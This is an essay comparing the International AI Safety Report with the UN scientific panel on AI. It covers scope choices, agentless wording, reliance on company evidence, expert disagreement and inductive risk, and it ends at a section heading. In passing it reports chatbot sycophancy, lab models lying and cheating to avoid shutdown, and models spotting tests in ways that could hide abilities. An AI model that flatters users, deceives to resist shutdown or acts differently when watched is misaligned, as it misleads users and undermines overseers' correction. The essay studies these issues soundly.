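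After extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They argue that a careful assessment is most useful where scientific understanding is most limited. They also wanted to complement work on the broader effects of AI, such as the UN Panel's. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

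The footnote is a decent disclosure, and better than many expert bodies manage. A report that covers too many subjects may cover them poorly, and readers can still find the missing sections in the 2025 edition. But the footnote leaves out market concentration and the research gap, the two dropped subjects that deal most directly with who has power over AI. The words "such as" may excuse this, since they mark the list as incomplete, and the writers may only have wanted a short footnote. Still, the omission was easy to miss. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who contributed a foreword to the 2026 edition, writes that it reviews wider impacts including "concentration of power", although no section is about that subject.

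The stated criterion also doesn't clearly explain which subjects stayed. Concentration arises at the frontier, since the 2026 edition puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organizations can pay. If thin evidence is the test, the environment should have stayed, because the UN Panel reports that nobody yet measures AI's environmental effects in a standard way over the whole life of a system. Yet the harms from AI-generated media stayed, although the report describes the evidence for them as robust. The writers probably combined the test with a judgement about which dangers a safety report should cover. The Bletchley declaration emphasised frontier risks but also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the mandate would have supported either scope.

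The plan to leave the broader subjects to the UN Panel was risky, because the panel's members had not yet met or chosen any topics when the 2026 edition came out. But the Preliminary Report does cover most of the dropped subjects, namely discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration and the gap between countries.

Copyright is the exception. In 2025 Bengio described a conflict over consent, compensation and control, in which AI developers train models on creative work and its owners respond by restricting access. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report mentions "legal clarity on copyrighted training data" as one of the conditions that help a country attract private investment in computing infrastructure, and elsewhere lists copyright among the bodies of law that may have to adapt. The panel did not decide against the owners, but its report mostly treats copyright as a problem for investors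 and gives little attention to the owners' complaint that companies used their work without asking.

### Four ways to leave something out

A missing topic is little evidence of a panel's politics unless we know why the panel left it out. The AI assessments omit topics because of their mandate, a lack of evidence, and the type of AI they chose to study. They also use wording that leaves out who acted.

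Exclusions are easiest to trace when they come from a mandate. The UN Panel does not discuss weapons because the General Assembly told it not to, so anyone who objects can complain to governments. The AI Safety Report leaves out the benefits of AI for a similar reason, though the exclusion is milder. Governments asked for a report on risks, and Bengio reminds readers that sound policy also has to weigh the benefits, which he calls vast.

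An assessment can reasonably leave out a subject for lack of evidence, but researchers do not study all subjects equally. The UN Panel acknowledges that economic studies of AI lean towards rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and that policies built on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It also lists the effects of the AI supply chain, from mining through data annotation to the disposal of hardware, among the questions it cannot yet answer confidently. If few economists study the annotators who label data and judge models' answers for use in training, a panel that reviews the literature will have little to report about them, and its readers may conclude that there is little to worry about.

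Thin evidence can also be a reason to include a subject. The 2026 edition has a section on loss of control partly because so much about it is uncertain, although the report judges that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it. The UN Panel does not yet know how far AI raises the danger of a deliberate pandemic, but it lists biotechnology among the areas where private actors might do catastrophic damage. Both decisions make sense if a severe harm deserves attention on weaker evidence than a moderate one. That is a judgement about inductive risk, and many people would share it. But neither body says how severe a harm must be to qualify, so a trade union asking why annotators have not yet been covered would have no rule to challenge.

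A panel's choice of which type of AI to study can exclude many risks without any discussion of them. The AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI because it has advanced especially fast and researchers have studied its risks less. A program that only scores loan applicants therefore falls outside the report, however many people it treats unfairly. The boundary depends partly on judgment. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to other tasks in biology. This is reasonable, and it brings in tools that matter for biological risk, but a narrower definition would have excluded them.

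The UN Panel also concentrates on general-purpose AI. It discusses systems built for one task mostly to illustrate benefits, such as screening more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and forecasting drought for farmers. Most of its examples of harm involve chatbots or generated images. It writes critically about surveillance and the algorithms that choose what people see online, but says little about how often single-purpose systems go wrong in welfare offices or banks.

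Omissions in wording are harder to notice than missing topics, because the assessment does cover the subject. Suppose a company sells software that works as designed, and its customers lawfully use it to dismiss half their staff. The AI Safety Report's scheme would class the harm as a systemic risk, because nobody acted maliciously and nothing malfunctioned. The 2026 edition defines systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment" of highly capable AI across society and the economy. That phrase doesn't identify the seller or the employers. The category is useful for harms with thousands of small causes, but it also includes harms better explained by a few decisions.

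### From "human-defined" to "perceive, learn and act"

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, thinks this kind of wording begins with the definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio compares four official definitions and examines how far each includes the people who build the systems.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Does it describe the system as designed? |
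|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| OECD, revised November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The UN Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects to both phrases. He argues that the verbs present autonomy as a property of the machine instead of something engineers gave it. The word "experience", in his view, makes a collection of other people's writing and pictures sound like the machine's own past, which draws attention away from how a company obtained them. He calls the result the "system from nowhere", an AI that acts in the world although nobody seems to have built it, set its goals or put it on sale. He argues that countries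 without their own AI researchers may rely on the panel's account and then write policies that make it hard to identify the people responsible.

He also connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about catastrophic risk. He argues that people who fear AI and people who sell it both describe it as enormously powerful, and that the warnings give the companies free advertising. He may be right, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

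The sequence of definitions is weaker evidence than it first appears. European legislators put "designed" back in after the OECD had taken it out, so the change has not been steady. A legal definition also doesn't have to mention the people responsible, because it settles which systems the law covers and other articles assign the duties. The UN Panel notes that under EU rules the providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents. A definition limited to "human-defined objectives" might even help a company avoid responsibility in a way that a vaguer phrase would not. Nobody writes down a complete list of objectives for a language model that has learned from billions of pages, so a lawyer could argue that such a model has no human-defined objectives and falls outside the law.

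The argument is stronger against the UN Panel, because the Preliminary Report is not a law with later articles that assign duties, so the panel has to identify who is responsible in its prose. Soon after the definition, the panel explains that models learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts, images and code. This passage includes people as the source of the material but leaves out the companies that collected it.

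### One sentence with the actors put back

Salvaggio picks out a passage on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that because humans prefer responses that agree with them, "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", and that they did so "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". This wording mentions only users, who have a preference, and chatbots, which are described as responding to it deliberately.

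An account of chatbot flattery that includes the companies might read as follows. Companies trained their chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers. Raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, so the training made the chatbots more flattering. The companies then released the chatbots, and companies that earn more from longer conversations had a reason to leave the flattery in.

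The new version is longer, and each of its claims needs support. The training method is well documented. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how developers reward a model for outputs that match human preferences and penalise it for others. The panel already accepts that people's liking for agreement causes the flattery. The claim about commercial motive is harder to support, because showing that anyone kept the flattery in order to sell more would take company documents or testimony. The panel also included a motive in its original sentence, "to prolong interactions", but attributed it to the chatbots, so nobody has to prove it.

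Salvaggio is not entirely clear about the motive either. He calls sycophancy "a byproduct of a business model based on user engagement", but also complains that the panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour. A by-product is not quite something a company engineered, and the difference would matter to a regulator. If flattery is an accident of training, the sensible response may be to test for it before release, but if managers noticed it and kept it because it was profitable, consumer protection law looks more relevant. The panel could have written that nobody outside the companies knows which is true, which would have been more informative to a minister than the sentence it published.

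The same test gives a different result for another phrase that Salvaggio criticises, the panel's reference to AI models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down". He argues that the models did not learn to lie, and that developers gave them prompts in which lying was one way to reach the objective. The panel's executive summary does say that this behaviour occurred in laboratory settings, and it would help to add that researchers set up an experiment in which a model could avoid a shutdown by deceiving them. But saying that the developers made the model lie would be misleading if they had wanted an honest one. The finding is worrying because the model did something its makers had not chosen, and a rule that every action must be attributed to a human would leave that out. Writers can name who built and tested a system without claiming that those people intended everything it did.

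The panel is also selective about which companies it names. It names ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA when it describes the chip industry, and Anthropic when it describes a model that finds software flaws. But when it describes the case of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot drew him into a sexualised fantasy, it refers only to "companies offering AI companions". Legal caution probably explains this, since families have sued and the courts have not yet ruled. The science is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues see no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, though they suspect that chatbots can worsen delusions in vulnerable people. But the panel still suggested a cause by titling the passage "Fatalities linked to sycophancy", and leaving out the company's name did not make that suggestion more careful.

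Salvaggio offers the IPCC as a model because its reports always state that human activity causes global warming. The comparison supports his case less than he thinks, because "human activity" doesn't identify which people are responsible. In Berlin, governments could agree on a summary of human emissions only after deleting the figures that showed which groups of countries produced them. A future UN report could likewise state on every page that humans build AI without identifying which humans.

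### Who decides, and could they decide otherwise?

Salvaggio overstates the point in claiming that the people responsible for the harms are effectively absent from the Preliminary Report, since the panel devotes a section to the few firms that train the most advanced models. It reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The panel concludes, under the label "business-led development", that many decisions about training data, safeguards and when to release a model are made inside private firms. It warns that such firms can charge high prices, capture their regulators and collect more personal data than is good for democracy.

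The panel also writes that "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable", citing research in which developers raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51% with further training, and by another 27% with different instructions. Salvaggio quotes the panel's statement that "The primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions" and wishes the rest of the report had followed from it. But the statement comes from a passage on how AI systems target and influence people, so neither Salvaggio nor a defender of the panel can treat it as a finding about AI harms in general. It does show that forty experts could agree to name design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm in that area.

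To present corporate power as a matter of choice, an assessment would need to name the companies that hold it and also explain who could act differently and what would probably follow. The panel mainly attributes concentration to the economies of scale in training large models, which create strong pressure towards centralization. This explanation is correct but incomplete, and it makes concentration sound like a property of the technology, just as the IPCC's cheapest pathways could make one distribution of effort look like a property of the climate.

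The responses the panel discusses follow from that explanation. They include more computing power for countries that lack it, models that anyone can download and adapt, more training for local experts, and coalitions of countries that pool their money and data. The panel adds that wider access would open "new markets for suppliers". These are real alternatives to the present situation, and poorer countries have asked for many of them. Nearly all of them would let more people take part in building and using general-purpose AI, or make them less dependent on those who build it now. The panel lists competition law and the question of "who owns the stack", meaning the whole chain from chips to finished models, among mechanisms that may warrant deeper study. It does not compare private ownership of the leading models with public ownership, or with breaking up the largest firms.

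Parts of a fuller comparison are scattered through the report. The panel thinks that systems built for a single task are easier to govern in high-stakes fields such as medicine, which argues for relying less on general-purpose models there. It recommends treating AI for agriculture as shared public infrastructure. It also notes that young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI have lost ground, while Danish studies show almost no effect, and concludes that the same technology has different results under different institutions. This suggests that a country's labour laws may matter as much as the technology.

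The panel's best example of a choice is a school experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand pupils. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, others with a version that gave hints and guided them step by step, and a third group had no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised performance by 48% and the guided version by 127%. In a later assessment, the pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the guided version reduced this harm. A school authority can compare the two designs and see what it might lose by picking the more convenient one, without the panel having to recommend either. The panel offers nothing comparable for concentration. It describes the present situation in detail but says little about how things would be under another arrangement.

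The panel raises the option of not building a system only once. In its section on AI agents, it writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should keep society from building and deploying systems that could do catastrophic harm. This is a strong statement for a body that may not prescribe policy, but the panel doesn't say who would decide that a system was that dangerous or what a society would lose by going without it. Restraint appears mainly as a company decision, since the panel reports elsewhere that some developers already hold back models above a level of risk they set themselves.

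The AI Safety Report has a similar gap, which the 2025 edition acknowledges. Bengio noted that the pace of progress may depend partly on how governments regulate AI, and that the report does not discuss how different approaches would affect it. The same edition has a heading declaring that "AI does not happen to us", because people's choices determine its future. That is a good answer to fatalism, but the edition does not cover what governments could do about the pace. The 2026 summary gives "bottlenecks in data or energy" as examples of why progress might slow, but does not mention a decision to slow it. The section on jobs goes further. It lists slowing deployment so that workers can adapt, and favouring AI that creates new tasks for people, among the measures researchers have proposed. It then describes the central challenge as helping workers without stalling productivity growth, which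 assumes that everybody shares the goal of growth.

A panel could fairly defend giving little space to the option of not building AI systems, since it can only review existing research and far more people have studied how to make these systems safer than what would happen without them. That does not justify omitting the option, particularly since people have publicly called for a pause in the development of more powerful models since 2023. Including it could make it look more feasible than it is, as happened with the IPCC's most ambitious emissions pathway. To avoid that, the panel would have to state what is unknown, including whether a ban could be enforced and which medical or scientific benefits would be delayed or lost.

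## Is there enough agreement about AI risk for a consensus report?

To weigh the risks of building an AI system against what society would lose without it, a panel has to judge how dangerous the system is. AI experts disagree about that far more than climate scientists disagree about whether people are warming the planet. They have less evidence, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the systems. Better evidence would narrow the disagreement but probably not end it, because experts also differ over how much danger justifies action.

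### Younger evidence, much of it from companies

The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a rise in carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and Charles Keeling began measuring the gas continuously in Hawaii in 1958. By the IPCC's first report, scientists therefore had thirty years of direct measurements. Research on general-purpose AI is much younger. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software.

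Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, reports that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year, yet researchers still have very little data on basic questions such as what people use AI models for. Bommasani, who helped write both full editions of the AI Safety Report, adds that its writers may use work that has not passed peer review. They choose sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also uses many preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Its section on measuring AI cites seventeen sources and lists ten of them as preprints, including the AI Safety Report, though some may have passed review since. A panel that insisted on peer review would probably have had little to say about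 the newest models.

Those models also change quickly. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a yearly report would have to raise the figure three- to eightfold each time. Tests also become less useful as scores rise. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once most models score near the top of a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell which is more capable, so they have to write a new one. Climate scientists, by contrast, can compare this year's temperature with that of 1960 on the same scale.

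Outsiders can also check the climate record. The American physicist Richard Muller doubted the results of the groups that compile temperatures from weather stations, so he recalculated the land record, with partial funding from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 he announced that he had found about the same warming. Nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on its newest model unless the company allows it.

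The UN Panel admits that safety evaluations are "designed largely by the companies being evaluated". Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and nobody outside verifies the risk thresholds that developers set for their releases. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel itself relies on evidence from companies. Its main example of dangerous cyber capabilities is Anthropic's model Mythos, and its account of the model draws heavily on reports by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which used such models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Outsiders can check part of that by inspecting the published code, but they would find it much harder to check a company's assurance that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

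Evidence from companies has some value. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and a firm that cared only about sales would have had little reason to report this. The panel would like independent assessment like that in the drug and aircraft industries. Drug companies also run many of their own trials, but regulators set the rules and can demand the data. Bengio and colleagues help readers somewhat by marking sources from AI companies with an asterisk. Eleven of the twelve language systems they list as examples have one, and the exception, Apertus, comes from Swiss public institutions.

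Even an honest tester can get the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. They also report that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. Since the errors can go in either direction, a panel can't correct for them by raising or lowering every score.

Climate assessments have similar weaknesses, such as emission pathways that come mostly from a few modelling groups. But the IPCC can build on a finding supported by many independent measurements, while the AI assessments have no equivalent finding about severe risks.

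### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* explains that the survey asked about outcomes like human extinction in four ways. The median answer was 5% on three questions and 10% on the other. This shows that worry about extinction extends beyond a few activists, but not that the chance is 5%, because there is no record of past cases to check such estimates against.

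Expert estimates also vary widely around the median. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Field contrasts two estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, puts it below 1%. If a panel agreed on a range covering both estimates, the range would be too wide to be useful to a minister.

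Field's own survey looks at the reasons. Of about 1,090 people contacted by email, 111 responded, rating their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives four of the statements.

| Statement | All: share who agree | Safety researchers: average | Academics: average | Industry: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
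| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The percentages for the first and last statements add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views can be consistent. A researcher who thinks the chance of disaster is 3%, but keeps reading that it is 50%, could consider the risk overstated and still want colleagues to worry about it.

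The sample is small, and only about one person in ten replied. About ten respondents (9%) are safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving subject, so they are better evidence of the kinds of disagreement than of its present size.

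### What the disagreement turns on

Field found that experts' answers fall into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving one, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves. The first group also tends to want more powerful AI sooner than the second does.

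Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

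This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than their colleagues about parts of ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could say that this is why they worry. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers and a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions shifted only slightly, and the data were too weak to show an effect. One short text is a poor test, but opinions would probably have shifted more if ignorance were the main cause.

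Field borrows another explanation from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophical one. Engineers start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems. People who take these different approaches can accept every published result and still disagree about what it means for 2035. Bengio also found in 2025 that experts interpreted the existing evidence differently, with some thinking severe dangers were decades away and others expecting them within a few years.

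Some of the disagreement is about how the economy will respond to AI, not about the technology itself. The UN Panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters about American productivity. Nearly all of their disagreement remained when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb it. Better tests of AI models would do little to settle this disagreement.

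Experts who disagree widely about AI risk can still produce a report together. The senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could endanger civilization, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues with Sayash Kapoor that it is a "normal technology". Kapoor was one of the report's writers. Bommasani explains that the report is mainly a synthesis, which collects evidence and identifies existing agreement, and that a synthesis needs much less agreement than a consensus does. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government.

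Bommasani would like AI researchers to go further and form a consensus, though not on everything. Climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and researchers who rank the risks differently can all support better ways of measuring them. Experts also broadly agree on measuring the "marginal" risk of models that anyone can download, meaning the risk these models add to what people can already do with existing tools, but they disagree about how large it is. This agreement is useful, but measuring only the added risk involves a judgement that today's risk is an acceptable starting point. Somebody who thinks today's risk is already too high would want to measure the total.

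### How much evidence is enough?

Experts who read the same study can also disagree because they fear different mistakes. This is the problem of inductive risk, and the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic account of it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so every scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly demand stronger evidence about the drug because a mistake there could kill somebody.

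Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the problem starts long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. One of her cases is a 1978 study in which scientists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the rats' livers in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. Some slides were borderline. Calling them cancerous raises the chance that regulators will ban a harmless dose, and calling them benign raises the chance that regulators will allow a harmful one. In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence to require, but they cannot replace evidence.

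AI companies already make decisions of this kind. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out a danger, a standard that requires much less evidence than showing that the danger exists. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but few people expect developers to rule out job losses in the same way before releasing a model. The difference rests on the judgement that severe harms deserve attention on weaker evidence, which also keeps loss of control in the assessments.

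### Experts who agree on 5%

A simple calculation shows how much depends on such judgements. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a fully effective safeguard costs C, and the harm it would prevent is L. If the probability of the harm is p, the expected loss without the safeguard is p × L. Acting pays when that is more than the cost, which means when

p > C/L

Suppose C is 2. If the harm, L, is 100, the safeguard is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2%. If L is 10, the probability must be above 20%. Two experts who both put the probability at 5% will therefore disagree about acting if one puts the harm at 100 and the other at 10. But two experts who put the probability at 3% and 30% should both want the safeguard if they both put the harm at 100. A panel may need less agreement on probabilities than it thinks, or may agree on them and still disagree about whether to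 act.

Researchers can try to estimate p, though the surveys show they are far from agreeing on a figure. Engineers and economists can estimate what a safeguard would cost a company, and epidemiologists can estimate how many people an engineered disease might kill. But as in the 1995 dispute over the price of a death, no research can show how many deaths equal a given loss of profit or of scientific freedom. Discounting future harm adds another moral choice to L. The formula also ignores who bears the burden and who benefits. A safeguard may put a start-up out of business while protecting people with no connection to the company.

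Real safeguards are seldom fully effective. If one prevents a quarter of the harm, the threshold becomes C/(0.25 × L), which is 8% when C is 2 and L is 100. The expert who wanted to act at 5% should now oppose the safeguard, even though the danger hasn't changed. Much of the argument over AI regulation is between people who agree that a risk is serious but disagree about whether a particular rule would reduce it.

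The evidence dilemma adds time to the calculation. Suppose a government can wait for better evidence, and that this evidence will show for certain whether the harm is coming. Let q be the chance that, if the harm is coming, the evidence arrives too late to prevent it. If the government acts now, it pays C. If it waits, it pays nothing when there was no danger, C when it learns of the danger in time, and L when it learns too late. The expected cost of waiting is

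p × [(1 − q) × C + q × L]

With p at 5%, C at 2 and L at 100, waiting has the lower expected loss as long as q is below about 39%. With L at 10, it always does. The case for acting early therefore depends on how probable a harm is, how fast it could arrive and whether anyone could reverse it. This version favors waiting by assuming clearer evidence than is usually available, but it also favors early action by assuming that an early safeguard will work.

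The two AI assessments describe the dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues say that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. In its executive summary, the UN Panel mentions only that the evidence might come too late, which makes waiting look like the only mistake. Both assessments also present the problem mainly as a shortage of evidence. But the two experts who agree on 5% don't lack evidence, and a minister who waited for more before deciding would still face their whole dispute.

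### Could a panel report probabilities and stop there?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do. A panel could tell governments that the chance of some harm is 5%, and each government could insert its own C and L. The IPCC's calibrated terms partly do this. The 2026 AI Safety Report also contains forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration.

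This would be better than a panel that tells readers only that a risk is "serious". Governments would have a number to argue with, and could not attribute their own tolerance for risk to the scientists. But the panel would still have to make value judgements. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the claim that the probability is correct. The philosopher Katie Steele added in 2012 that experts have to fit their beliefs into a standard scale like the IPCC's, often imperfectly. Experts who choose between two neighbouring terms are therefore also choosing which way to err.

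The larger difficulty comes earlier, when a panel decides what counts as evidence. Bengio and colleagues report robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while evidence about some future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. If a panel admits only harms that people have already suffered, its probability for loss of control will be close to zero, or it will have no probability to report. If it also admits laboratory studies in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, the probability will be higher, and admitting theoretical arguments will raise it again. Each rule sets a threshold before anyone has calculated C/L, and governments will see only the resulting probability.

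Wording can also set the burden of proof. The UN Panel writes that "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." The panel could have written, just as accurately, that nobody has yet shown how often such violations cause serious harm outside laboratories. Readers would then expect critics to prove that agents are dangerous, rather than expecting developers to prove that they are safe.

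None of this makes the probabilities arbitrary. A panel can show how its estimate changes when it includes or leaves out each type of evidence, so governments can see how much depends on that choice. In practice, though, few of the severe risks have enough evidence of any type to support a number that the panel would defend.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and companies discuss this question as one of evidence-based AI policy. The dispute is about what governments should do while they lack evidence, since hardly anyone opposes using it.

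Bommasani wants policymakers to prioritize rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, and defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. Public health has formal systems for grading evidence this way, and AI has nothing as mature. Bommasani accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but argues for pursuing them aggressively, because governments will otherwise make important policy without consulting scientists.

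In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell support using evidence but raise the opposing worry that governments that demand too much of it before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure leave less evidence than others. They also note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation, a tactic that is especially convenient for an industry that controls much of the data.

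The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is a good reason to be wary of motives, but it cannot show that any particular call for evidence is insincere or wrong. In both cases the danger turned out to be real. Governments have sometimes acted on fears that proved exaggerated, and historians have studied those cases less. A high standard of evidence protects people from useless rules, some of which would hurt small firms more than large ones that can afford lawyers.

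The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Casper and his co-authors want the first AI regulations to produce evidence by requiring companies to reveal more about their systems. Bommasani and others similarly recommended in *Science* in 2025 that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. The UN Panel's complaint about company-designed tests supports both recommendations. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 AI Safety Report.

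Rules that require companies to share information cost little compared with a ban, so even a small probability of harm can justify them. People with very different estimates of the danger can therefore support such rules. They will still disagree about expensive measures, such as delaying a model for a year, and about who should have to prove their case in the meantime.

Governments have openly decided before whether to act while the science is uncertain. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. IPCC scientists could describe how uncertain they were in the panel's first report, published two years earlier, but they could not have derived this rule from their data, so diplomats had to negotiate it.

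## Do the assessments reduce political conflict?

The diplomats who negotiated the 1992 climate convention had the IPCC's first report to work from. Defenders of expert assessments hope for more negotiations like this, because rival governments that accept the same facts can spend their time arguing about what to do. Critics predict that expert agreement will instead end the argument, because officials will present a choice as settled and anyone who objects will seem to be disputing the science. Both predictions can be tested against what people do after a report comes out.

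### Which events would count

People can fight over a panel itself, including whether it should exist, who sits on it and whether to endorse its reports. They can also fight over the choices it describes, such as how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. A dispute over a panel's membership doesn't show that people are also debating how much risk to accept.

Sarewitz expects each new report to give people more facts to fight over, which complicates any test of whether assessments reduce conflict. He would reverse the order of the linear model, so that a society first settles the value dispute politically, because research can do little to solve the problem until then.

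A critic who borrowed from Sarewitz could explain any outcome, taking little conflict as evidence that the experts had closed the debate and heavy conflict as evidence that the debate had moved to the wrong subject. To avoid this, critics have to say in advance what would support their view. Supporting evidence could include officials citing a report as the reason no choice remains, negotiators dropping an option because a report left it out, or opponents of a policy getting a hearing only by attacking the science. The critique would be weaker if people used the same findings to argue for different policies, or openly defended their choices on grounds of cost, fairness or sovereignty. The defenders' prediction would be supported if governments stopped disputing the facts, and weakened if they ignored the report.

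### One verb in Katowice

Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C in October 2018 and met two months later for the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Small island states and many other countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, and the American delegation said that welcoming it would amount to endorsing it. The conference decides by consensus, so the four countries could block the wording. Ruenna Haynes, a delegate from Saint Kitts and Nevis, called it ludicrous that countries could not welcome a report they had requested. A week later the conference agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" and invite countries to use the information in it.

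Nobody in this dispute had to say how much warming they would accept, or explain to the islanders why. The four governments all had large oil industries, and arguing about a verb let them resist stricter targets without defending their own position. Sarewitz would see this as a disguised conflict over values. The dispute is weaker evidence that the IPCC had closed a debate, since the same conference went on to negotiate and agree most of the rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement. It doesn't support the IPCC's defenders any better, since the four governments had approved the summary and still resisted its use.

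In January 2026 President Trump went much further, ordering the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the UN climate convention and dozens of other international bodies that his administration considers contrary to American interests. Universities and scientific societies with observer status can still nominate American scientists as authors. But a government that leaves loses its say over the summaries, and other countries lose the chance to hold it to a text it has approved. Thirty years of shared assessments did not prevent the world's second-largest emitter from withdrawing. The withdrawal reflects conflict over the panel itself, and is weak evidence about whether Americans have stopped arguing over climate policy.

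### Protesters, a court and two numbers

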